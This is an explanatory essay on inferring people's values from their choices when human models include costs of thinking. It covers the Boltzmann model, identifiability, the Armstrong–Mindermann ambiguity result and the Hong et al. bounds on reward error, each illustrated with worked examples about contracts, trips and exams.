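# Does a better-fitting model of human thinking costs recover people's values more accurately?

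## Thinking costs in models of human choice, and what it means to recover values

Researchers in several fields try to infer what people care about from their choices. Economists who study sequences of decisions call this work dynamic discrete choice; machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and finds that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics. Newer models account for the effort of thinking, which leads people to skip comparisons, look only a little way ahead, and stop deliberating when they tire of it. These models usually predict behaviour better, but it is harder to establish whether they also recover people's values more accurately.

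### From values to actions and back

A person's *values* are what the person cares about. Values can't be observed directly and aren't numbers, so an analyst represents them with a *reward function*, which gives each possible outcome a score. The analyst also assumes a *human model*, a rule that turns a reward function into probabilities of actions.

In an invented example, Ana's phone, insurance and electricity contracts come up for renewal from time to time. Each time, she can let the old contract roll over or search for a cheaper one. She may value money, free evenings and perhaps loyalty to a supplier. The analyst might score the old contract at 0 and a cheaper one at 2, and the human model then gives the probability that someone with those scores will search. The analyst has a record only of what Ana did, not of her values or how likely she was to search.

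*Inverse planning* runs the chain backwards. The analyst tries out candidate reward functions, computes how probable each would make the recorded actions, and favours the ones that make them most probable. In the Bayesian version the analyst also weighs how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) · P(R)

The human model supplies the term P(actions | R), so a mistake in it passes straight into the conclusion about R.

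Reward functions are useful for predicting how people will behave when conditions change. An analyst who only wanted to predict more of the same behaviour could simply imitate the recorded behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car buyers wanted and then simulated their choices under other tax rates.

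### The Boltzmann model, without and with a cost

The most common human model is the *Boltzmann model*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) ∝ exp{β R(a)}

Here R(a) is the reward that action a leads to, including any later consequences, and β sets the amount of noise. The person picks at random when β = 0 and picks the best action almost every time when β is large. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people choose what is best for them, but partly for reasons the analyst cannot see, so their choices look random to the analyst.

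With two actions, the formula makes the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equal to β times the difference in their rewards. Suppose Ana searches for a cheaper contract on 27 occasions out of 100. The log-odds of searching are then about −1, so with β = 1 the cheaper contract's reward must be about 1 point lower than the old one's. Any positive β gives the cheaper contract the lower reward, so an analyst who uses this model has to conclude that Ana would rather pay more.

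Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, locate the fault precisely. The probability of an action in the Boltzmann model depends on how good the action really is, and not on what it costs the person to find that out. The simplest repair is to subtract that cost:

P(a) ∝ exp{β[R(a) − c·d(a)]}

The quantity d(a) is how much thinking the action requires, and c is a *cost parameter*, the price of one unit of thinking on the same scale as the rewards. Any human model with one or more such parameters is a *cost-augmented model*. If searching takes one unit of thinking and rolling over takes none, then a reward of 2 and a cost of 3 again give −1, and again 27 searches in 100. Ana now wants the cheaper contract but does not find it worth the search. (If every action took the same amount of thinking, the cost would cancel out of the formula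 and leave no trace in her behaviour.)

The noise parameter β and the thinking cost c can overlap. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes how an agent that trades reward against the informational cost of deliberating chooses somewhat randomly, much as in the Boltzmann model. A low β can therefore be a sign of costly thinking. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that the best-fitting β for people's choices fell as their surroundings became less predictable, and interprets the fall as people saving effort. An analyst who adds c to a model that already contains β may therefore be adding a second thinking cost to one that β already captures.

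### What the cost can consist of

The most literal version is a cost for each planning step. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, estimates such costs with the *Mouselab planning task*, a laboratory game in which people pay to uncover the gains and losses along a route before choosing it. Because each uncovering is a click, the experimenter can observe the planning as well as the final choice. Felso's fullest model has five cost parameters. One is the same for every click, and another adds 1, 2 or 3 units depending on how many steps ahead the uncovered location is. The probability of each click then follows a Boltzmann rule applied to its estimated benefit minus these costs. (Felso's β is a temperature, so a larger value means *more* randomness, the reverse of the convention above.) Felso also gives the everyday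 example of a traveller who finds comparing trains and flights to a conference so tiring that they put off booking until the week before.

Other models limit how far ahead a person looks. For example, a cook who reads only the first five steps of a recipe before starting, and learns at step six that the dough must rest overnight, has planned to a depth of five. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* lists related ways to reduce thinking, such as dropping a line of thought as soon as one step in it appears unpromising. A depth limit is an extreme form of thinking cost, which is zero up to a certain step and too high beyond it for the person ever to plan further.

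The limited resource can instead be attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) penalize a simulated driver one unit for every object it keeps in mind. A driver who wants to overtake does well to attend to the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, and to ignore a third car parked at the roadside, because attending to that car would add a unit of penalty and change nothing.

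Finally, the time spent thinking is itself a cost. In the simulations of *Pause before action*, the benefit of further thought levels off while its cost keeps rising, so the net benefit peaks and then falls. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* studies the same trade-off in chess players, who have to decide on each move how much longer to think.

### Why researchers add costs

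An analyst whose model has no term for thinking costs will mistake a failure to plan for a lack of interest in the outcome. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. An agent heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the path to the orange one is harder to work out, though not longer. The agent's preference is the same in both mazes. The Boltzmann model has no term for the difficulty of the search, so it cannot account for the switch.

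Similar errors occur in other settings. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper has no effective way to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, so they buy the other one. A robot that overlooks this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. *Measuring the costs of planning* suggests that people who neglect long-term consequences may do so because looking further ahead takes increasing effort, not because they are indifferent to the future.

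In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to measure how much damage such mistakes do. They generated behaviour from artificial people with known rewards and known quirks, such as short-sightedness, and then inferred the rewards as if these people were merely noisy. The results could be less accurate than the analyst's initial guess. For example, one artificial person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. An analyst using a Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward cannot be worth much less than the distant one. But in many cases it was enough to assume the right type of quirk, even with the wrong strength.

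Making the reward function more flexible does not always compensate for leaving out a thinking cost. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver inclined to overlook ice, then fitted the driver's routes with a model that assumed unlimited attention but allowed a bonus for driving on ice. The best fit was noisier than the simulated driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided an ice patch that the driver often crossed. This is good evidence against the cost-free model in that one scenario, which the researchers chose to show that such a failure can happen. It is not yet evidence about inferring values, because they took the driver's true rewards as known and estimated only the attention.

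### Predicting choices and recovering values

Predictive fit and value recovery are different measures of success that are easy to confuse. *Predictive fit* is how much probability the fitted model gives to behaviour, whether recorded or new. *Value recovery* is how close the inferred reward function comes to the true one. Anyone with the data can compute predictive fit, but measuring value recovery requires the true reward function, which nobody has for real people. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. They point out that asking people for their reward functions would not remove the difficulty, because the experimenter would then need assumptions about how people report them.

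A model can predict people's choices well without recovering their values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds limited look-ahead, which varies with the situation, to a standard method for inferring rewards from behavior. The study tested the model on people who crossed a simulated road or overtook cars on a simulated highway. On rounds not used for fitting, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 in the crossing task and from 0.629 to 0.718 in the highway task. Plain imitation predicted best, at 0.689 and 0.794, but it has no reward function and so recovers no values. The rewards inferred with look-ahead correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two training runs of a single method agreed only slightly better than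 that on the crossing task and about as well on the highway, so much of the difference may be training noise. It remains unknown which set of rewards is closer to what the participants cared about.

A cost-augmented model can go wrong in two ways. One is *overfitting*, in which the model picks up chance features of a sample and so predicts new data from the same source worse. If Ana's few recorded searches happened to fall on Tuesdays, a model with a separate thinking cost for each weekday would fit them well and then fail on the next batch. More data fixes this. The other is *misattribution*, in which the model attributes to a thinking cost what is due to the person's values, or the reverse. Misattribution can persist even with unlimited data and perfect prediction. Suppose Ana does not mind comparing contracts at all, but likes her present suppliers and wants to stay with them. The model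 with a reward of 2 and a cost of 3 still predicts 27 searches in 100, and its predictions will stay correct for as long as she has to do her own searching.

The difference between the two accounts matters when somebody else does the thinking. If an automated assistant compares the contracts for Ana, d falls to zero and only R guides the choice. With a reward of 2, the formula now gives an 88 percent chance that she would take the cheaper contract; with a reward of −1, the chance is still 27 percent. Both accounts fit everything Ana did on her own equally well, but the assistant should switch her to the cheaper contract if weariness held her back and leave her contract alone if loyalty did. Ana may also care about effort, but the effort of comparing contracts has no bearing on which one suits her once she no longer has to make it.

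### Two positions

Some researchers expect better human models to yield more accurate inferred rewards, because a model closer to how people actually choose should distort the inference less. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, make the most careful case for this. They accept that very small errors in the human model can in principle ruin the inference, but they regard such errors as contrived. They prove a bound on the reward error under conditions they consider mild, roughly that raising an option's reward never makes a person less likely to choose it. Under those conditions, improving the human model makes the inferred rewards more accurate. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, are more cautious. Their model predicted people's moves in a cooking game far better than the Boltzmann model did,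 and they hope it would also improve reward inference. They did not test this, because the reward in their game was known.

The other camp holds that extra freedom in the model lets an analyst attribute to thinking costs what is really due to values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour, so an observer who could predict every action would still not know which pair was right. They argue that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem. A traveller who books late because planning is hard can leave the same record as one who books late because the trip hardly matters to them. To tell them apart, the analyst needs assumptions about people that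 the record does not supply.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that, with the right human model, the data determine a single reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal which human model is right. In practice, they disagree about whether better predictive fit shows that the human model is closer to how a person really decides, or only that the model as a whole is closer to what the person did.

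A sequence of checks can help determine whether a better fit makes a particular cost-augmented model recover values more accurately. The first check, made before any fitting, is whether the costs and rewards are *identifiable*, meaning that no other value of a parameter, with the rest of the model readjusted, would produce the same behaviour. The second is whether the model meets the theoretical conditions under which a more accurate human model guarantees a more accurate reward. The next checks cover the priors on costs and values, the choice of held-out data, and the comparison of rival models, including whether that comparison can tell them apart. The last checks use experiments that change the cost of thinking while values stay fixed, and then evidence about values that does not come from choices.

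## Checking whether the choices can separate costs from values

An invented example shows how a better-fitting model can recover a person's values less accurately. A traveller repeatedly chooses between staying at home and taking a trip. Each trip has a quality, which an analyst knows, and takes 0, 1 or 2 hours of travel. After watching him for years, the analyst finds that the log-odds of going equal the trip's quality minus a penalty of 0 for no travel, 1 for one hour and 4 for two hours.

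Two different worlds would produce this record. In world A, the traveller plans trips without effort and dislikes travel by the square of the hours. In world B, he dislikes travel by 1 point per hour, and the two-hour trip also carries a thinking cost of 2 because it is the only one that needs planning. The total penalty for the two-hour trip is 4 in both worlds, and everything else that affects his choices is also the same, so a longer record would not distinguish them.

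The analyst first fits a model without thinking costs, in which dislike is proportional to the hours. No single dislike per hour, k, can produce penalties of both 1 and 4. A least-squares fit to the log-odds minimizes (k − 1)² + (2k − 4)², which gives k = 1.8 and penalties of 1.8 and 3.6. The analyst then adds a parameter for the thinking cost of the two-hour trip. The model then fits exactly, with a dislike of 1 per hour and a thinking cost of 2.

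| | One hour | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty visible in the choices | 1 | 4 |
| True dislike of the journey in world A | 1 | 4 |
| True dislike of the journey in world B | 1 | 2 |
| Inferred dislike, model without costs | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Inferred dislike, cost-augmented model | 1 | 2 |

In world B the cost-augmented model recovers the traveller's values exactly. In world A it puts the value of a two-hour journey at −2 when the truth is −4, and the model with the poorer fit comes much closer, at −3.6. (For the one-hour journey the cost-augmented model is right in both worlds.)

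The error matters when someone else does the planning. Suppose a helper offers to plan a two-hour trip of quality 3. The traveller then has no thinking cost, so the cost-augmented model scores the trip at 3 − 2 = +1 and the helper recommends going. That is the right advice in world B, but in world A the trip is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the traveller, who would be better off at home. The model without costs scores the trip at −0.6, so a helper using it would give the right advice in world A and the wrong advice in world B.

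### What the choices determine

For each length of trip, the traveller's choices determine only the sum of his dislike and his thinking cost. If that sum is 4 for a two-hour trip, his dislike could be 4 with no thinking cost, or 3 with a thinking cost of 1, or 2 with a thinking cost of 2. Neither quantity is identifiable, because a change in one can always be offset by a change in the other.

An analyst who checks only the fitted model will miss this. The cost-augmented model above assumes that dislike grows in a straight line with trip length. The one-hour trips therefore set the dislike at 1 per hour, and the cost has to be 2, since any other value fits worse. The cost parameter is identifiable within that model, in both world A and world B, only because of the straight-line assumption. The check therefore has to use a reward function as flexible as the person's values might be.

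Data on longer trips would only partly help. For a three-hour trip, the penalty would be 9 in world A and 5 in world B if the thinking cost is still 2. But if longer trips are harder to plan, a penalty of 9 could also be a dislike of 3 plus a thinking cost of 6.

When choices have later consequences, the reward function is ambiguous even without thinking costs. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that with n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward function has nk entries. The choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. With 10 situations and 3 actions, the analyst has 20 numbers from which to infer 30 rewards. A separate thinking cost for every action would add as many as 30 more unknowns and no new information.

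Cao and colleagues also describe exactly which reward functions fit. They consider a person who follows a Boltzmann model that takes future rewards into account, with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The analyst can pick any number v(s) as the value of being in each situation s, and exactly one reward function then reproduces the choices:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

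Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and the last term is the average value of the situation s′ that follows. The simplest option is to set every v to zero, which makes the reward for each action the logarithm of π(a|s), divided by β. Rawat and Rust use this case to show that a reward function can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

Suppose a student can revise this evening for an exam tomorrow. Revising is worth −1 to her and taking the exam after revising is worth +3, compared with 0 if she does neither. Rewards of +1 for revising and +1 for the exam give the same total, 2, so they predict the same choice. But if the school cancels the exam, only the second set of rewards predicts that she would still want to revise.

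### When the human model is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows at least the general form of the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They prove that any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the person's behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and outputs that behaviour regardless.

Some of these pairs are absurd but very simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. In one, the traveller cares about nothing and acts as he does anyway. In another, he wants exactly what he does at each moment, including missing his train. In a third, he hates everything he does and always picks the worst option. Any sensible account also has a mirror image, in which the person's values are reversed and so is the way he pursues them.

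Observing the person in more places does not help here, though it usually helps with ambiguous rewards. The degenerate pairs reproduce whatever the person does, so they fit behaviour in ten cities as well as in one. New surroundings are informative only if something other than the observed behaviour constrains the planner, so that the analyst cannot revise it to fit each new observation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that generates the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A degenerate pair consists of the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. The mirror image of a sensible account needs only two extra minus signs, so a preference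 for simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account would be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but their case here is weaker. They point to the detail it would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even a very detailed account could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. A conference reviewer called an early formal version of their claim a strong assumption without justification, though their reply persuaded the reviewer. The mirror-image problem does not depend on whether sensible accounts are more complex.

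Scientists can often live with theories that no observation could tell apart, because either one will do for making predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up post, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts. The choice between rival accounts of someone's values can matter even when no observation could tell them apart, because an assistant may act on them, as with Ana's contracts.

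*Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. It argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so the rest of the information must come from another source. For example, the traveller's choices supply two penalties, but the analyst wants three numbers: his dislike of a one-hour journey, his dislike of a two-hour journey and his thinking cost.

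Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about values and rationality that did not come from observation alone, and they hope that a small number of such assumptions will be enough. Modest assumptions do rule out the degenerate pairs:

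- If people get what they want more often than chance would allow, the traveller does not always pick the worst option, and his values are not the reverse of what they seem.
- If behaviour responds to rewards, he does not care about nothing.
- If values depend on a few lasting features, such as the quality of a trip and the hours of travel, he does not have a separate desire for every single act.

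An analyst could also learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. But world A and world B both satisfy every assumption on the list. In each, the traveller likes good trips, dislikes travel and mostly acts on those preferences. Modest assumptions rule out the absurd cases, but they don't settle whether he dislikes long journeys or finds them tiring to plan.

### People who look less far ahead

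Knowing the human model exactly does not always solve the problem either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who weight a reward t steps away by d(t). The standard choice is exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, but hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), is generally thought to match human behaviour better. A limit on planning depth can be written the same way, with d(t) = 1 for the first n steps and 0 after that.

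Skalse and Abate illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits +30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at first, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. Someone who does not foresee the change of mind buys the membership and goes home, and someone who foresees it never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting, so an analyst also has to know how people deal with their own changes of mind.

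The main theorem assumes that the analyst knows all of this and has unlimited data. Even then, for any true reward function, there is another that leads the person to make exactly the same choices but would change the choices of someone who discounts differently. This holds in nearly every environment where a task must end within a fixed number of steps, provided the two people give different relative weights to the next step. If their weights differ only for later steps, as with a five-step planner and an unlimited planner, the theorem guarantees this only in some environments.

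In an extreme case, a student never thinks beyond the current evening and chooses between revision and television based only on that night's rewards. She would make the same choices whether passing the exam was worth 3 points to her or 100. A tutor planning on her behalf needs to know how much passing is worth to her, but couldn't work it out from any record of her evenings.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to help people plan further ahead than they do themselves. But the theorem shows only that a rival reward function exists, not that it is plausible or that using it would do much harm. The theorem also allows the reward to vary freely across situations and actions. Restricting the reward to a simpler form may remove the ambiguity, but the conclusion then depends on that restriction, as it did on the straight line in the travel example.

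### Comparing people who share their values

Other people's choices can sometimes supply the information that one person's choices lack. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people have the same reward function but different discount factors, and the analyst knows both factors, their choices usually determine the reward function up to a constant. Choices made under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments do the same.

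Suppose a second student has the same values as the one who could revise for tomorrow's exam, but gives tomorrow half the weight of today. If revising is worth −1 and the exam +3, her log-odds of revising are −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and with β = 1 she revises on 62 evenings out of 100. If both are worth +1, her log-odds are 1.5 and she revises on 82. We can therefore use her choices to tell these two reward functions apart, which we could not do with the first student's.

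The comparison works poorly if the two students discount almost equally, because small errors in estimating their choices then cause large errors in the estimated rewards. It can also fail if the analyst does not know how the students discount. For example, the second student's log-odds are again 0.5 if revising is worth 0, the exam is worth 2 and she gives tomorrow a weight of one quarter.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated experts who shared one reward function but discounted the future differently. They treated the discount factors as unknown and searched for every combination that could explain the experts' behaviour. With three experts, only the true discount factors explained the behaviour in each of three small test environments. With only two experts in one of these environments, every pair of discount factors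 they tried came with a reward function that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, but about 40 percent of those reward functions performed poorly on new tasks.

The two-expert result shows that a model can fit perfectly with the wrong planning horizon and the wrong rewards. A third expert helps because each additional person adds more equations than unknowns. It is less clear that this would work with real people, because the simulated experts had identical values by design and followed the assumed planning rule exactly. If two real travellers differ in how often they take long trips, they may plan differently, or one may like trains more. An analyst who assumes they have the same values will attribute the whole difference to planning.

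### What economists assume instead

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have worked on this problem for decades. They usually add explicit restrictions to the model until only one reward function fits. Rawat and Rust describe a common restriction, treating the reward of one action in every situation as known. Fixing the reward of this *anchor action* supplies the one missing number per situation. In a study of serialized fiction that they discuss, Lee and colleagues set the reward for abandoning a series to zero and inferred the rewards for continuing to read relative to that.

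Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. An anchor also doesn't help separate costs from values. In the travel example, staying at home already has a reward of 0 and no thinking cost, yet the analyst still cannot tell world A from world B.

An *exclusion restriction* is better suited to that purpose. It is an assumption that some observable factor affects one part of the model and not another. To separate thinking costs from values, the factor must make a decision easier or harder without making the options better or worse.

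Ana's 27 searches in 100 fit either a reward of 2 with a thinking cost of 3 or, if she is loyal to her supplier, a reward of −1 with no thinking cost. Some renewal letters might include a table of rival offers that halves the work of comparing them. If that work was holding her back, the table cuts her thinking cost to 1.5, so her log-odds of searching rise from −1 to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and she searches 62 times in 100. If she is loyal, she still searches 27 times in 100.

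The analyst also needs to know how much work the table saves. If it saves all the work instead of half, the same rise to 62 searches implies a cost of 1.5 and a reward of 0.5. The rise shows that thinking costs matter to Ana, but the analyst can't use it to put a figure on her values without a measure of effort.

The restriction itself can also fail. A supplier who prints rivals' prices may seem more honest and so win Ana's loyalty, or the suppliers who send such tables may be better companies to begin with. Either way, the letters change the value of staying as well as the cost of searching. Sending the tables at random would deal with the second problem but not the first. (Random assignment could separate the two worlds of the travel example as well, if a helper planned some of the trips.)

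Economists use similar restrictions to learn how much people care about the future. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord, who showed that certain restrictions on rewards make the discount factor (the weight people give to future rewards) identifiable if people's expectations about the future are accurate. One such restriction is that some factor changes an action's future consequences but not its immediate reward. If a person's present choices respond strongly to that factor, the person cares a good deal about the future.

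### Deciding whether the ambiguity matters

An analyst does not always need to resolve every ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general test: whether all the reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result in the intended use. If so, the analyst can use any of them. Otherwise, a better method of analysing the same data will not help, because the data do not contain the information needed to tell the reward functions apart.

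The same test works for a cost-augmented model if the analyst considers the reward function and the cost parameters together. The analyst lists the changes to them that leave every predicted choice the same, then checks which of those changes would alter a decision.

| Change that leaves the predicted choices the same | Decisions it could alter |
|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every option in a single choice | None between those options |
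| Double all rewards and costs, and halve β | Comparisons with another person's rewards |
| Move reward from a later step to an earlier one, as with the exam and the revision | Plans for a world where actions have different consequences |
| Count part of a thinking cost as dislike, or the reverse | Any decision where somebody else does the thinking |

To find such changes in a complicated model, the analyst can fix the thinking cost at several different values and refit everything else each time. If the fit stays equally good, the choices contain no information about the cost. This check works only if the reward function is flexible enough. A model with a separate dislike for each length of trip would fit equally well at costs of 0, 1, 2 or 3, but a model with a straight-line dislike of travel would fit best at 2, so the analyst would see no sign of trouble.

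Even then, the helper can learn something from the traveller's choices. Suppose the analyst assumes only that the one-hour trip needs no planning, that thinking costs are never negative and that two hours of travel are at least as bad as one. The traveller's dislike of a two-hour journey must then lie between 1 and 4. The helper can safely recommend any two-hour trip with a quality above 4 and advise against any with a quality below 1. For a trip of quality 3, the right advice depends on how much of the penalty is thinking cost, which the helper cannot learn by watching more choices of the same kind.

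## What a more accurate human model guarantees about the inferred reward

Even if an analyst can use a person's choices to separate thinking costs from values, the human model will still be wrong in places, because nobody knows exactly how people decide. Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, improving the model also improves the inferred reward. They also proved that without those conditions the inference can fail badly.

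### A nearly perfect model can give a very wrong reward

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's true behaviour. If a person chooses option a with probability p(a) and the model predicts q(a), the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a) / q(a)]

The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and large if the model gives very low probability to things the person often does. For example, Ana searches for a cheaper contract 27 times in 100. A model that predicts 50 searches in 100 has a divergence of 0.11, and one that predicts 2 has a divergence of about 0.5.

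The reward function is a list of numbers, θ. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between the inferred numbers, θ̂, and the true ones, θ*.

Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any task with continuous actions, any human model, any recorded data and any tolerance ε, however small. There is then a possible person who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward the analyst gets badly wrong:

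sup KL < ε, yet ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ · sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The right-hand side is half the largest squared error possible.

Their example works like a thermostat dial that runs from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 like the cold, and people with θ near 1 like warmth. The analyst sees one setting, 1, and infers that the person loves warmth. But suppose people who like the cold are also strongly drawn to a very narrow range of settings right next to 1, which includes the one the analyst saw. The range is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the model's divergence is tiny.

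Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data fall. That seems right. A thinking cost that slightly affects many choices is not this kind of quirk.

### Conditions under which a better model helps

Their second theorem rules such quirks out and gives a bound:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · E[KL(π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̂(·|s; θ*))]

Here π* is the person's true behaviour, π̂ is the model's prediction, and the average on the right is taken over the situations s that the person meets. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

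The constant κ (c in the original) comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature κ, so it has no second peak and no flat stretch. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla.

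They also found a simple case where the condition fails. In a small grid, the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and moving up is the best choice only when θ is below 4 or above 6. An analyst who sees the person move up therefore can't tell whether θ is low or high. Thinking costs could produce a similar pattern. Someone might keep a default option when the stakes are low, switch after a quick comparison when they are higher, and return to the default after careful study when they are very high.

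Even when the condition holds, the bound can be loose. In a Boltzmann model with two options, one unknown reward and β = 1, κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the range of rewards considered, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the rewards can differ by up to 4, p can reach 98 percent and 2/κ is about 113. The guarantee is weak for people who almost always make the same choice, because large changes in their rewards barely change what they do.

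The condition also applies to each choice separately. A single choice between two options can determine only one number, so the condition fails for two-option choices whenever θ has more than one entry. The argument still works if the curve bends enough on average across all the recorded choices.

### The experiments

Hong and colleagues then tested more natural errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated agent could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a closer waypoint worth 1. There was lava along the way, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going astray. The analyst inferred the value of the goal by assuming that the agent was noisy but otherwise planned well. In fact, some agents underestimated the chance of going astray and others gave too little weight to the future. Both the divergence and the reward error grew with these biases, and a small divergence went with a small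 reward error.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The task was to infer the pad's horizontal position from simulated pilots who either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

These results are a better guide than the theory to how much harm a particular bias does. Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. For the grid worlds' five actions and top reward of 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.95 for 0.98 gives a limit of 900, which is far too high to be useful.

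In the last experiment, 10 people played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program on the pooled recordings to imitate the players, and treated it as the true human. They then built a series of human models that acted like this program with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, the divergence and the reward error both fell.

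This is good evidence that a model closer to the truth can yield a better reward, but not that adding parameters does so. The researchers used the imitator as the true human policy, so they knew that policy, and they set α themselves. An analyst who adds a thinking cost has no true policy to copy and has to fit both the cost and the reward to the same choices.

### Good fit is not the accuracy in the theorem

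The bound measures the model's error at the person's *true* reward. Predictive fit measures it at the *inferred* reward, after the analyst has adjusted everything to match the data. With unlimited data, the argument for the bound shows how the two are related:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · [loss(θ*) − loss(θ̂)] ≤ (2/κ) · KL at θ*

The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each recorded choice, so a lower loss means a better fit. The first inequality holds because the loss has curvature of at least κ, so it rises by at least κ/2 times the squared distance from its minimum. The second holds because no model predicts better than the true probabilities, and the model's loss at θ* exceeds that of the true probabilities by the KL divergence.

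The reward error therefore depends on how much better the inferred reward predicts than the true reward does. The analyst can compute loss(θ̂) but not loss(θ*). Adding a thinking cost usually lowers loss(θ̂), but this tightens the first bound only if loss(θ*) falls by more than loss(θ̂) does.

Suppose Ana is loyal to her supplier, so the cheaper contract's reward is −1, and she has no thinking cost. One analyst uses a model with no thinking cost, and another assumes a thinking cost of 3.

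| | Model without costs | Model with a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | −1 | 2 |
| Divergence at the inferred reward | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence at the true reward | 0 | 0.5 |
| Squared reward error | 0 | 9 |
| Bound on the squared error | 0 | 58 |

Both models predict her 27 searches perfectly. At her true reward, however, the model with a cost predicts only 2 searches in 100. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the analysts can't use it to choose between the models, because they would already need to know Ana's reward to fill in the third row. If she is weary rather than loyal, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, the model without costs is the inaccurate one, with a divergence of 1.0 at the true reward.

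The theorem also assumes that a single reward fits best. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They define the true reward as the one that best explains the recorded choices under the true human model, so the bound does not cover errors caused by too little data either.

Fitting a thinking cost can make the assumption fail even where it held before. Ana's reward and thinking cost can rise together without changing any prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction, κ is zero and the bound is infinite. If the data separate the two only weakly, κ is positive but small, and the bound is loose. The model must also be able to represent the true reward. It could not in world A of the travel example, where the traveller's dislike did not grow linearly.

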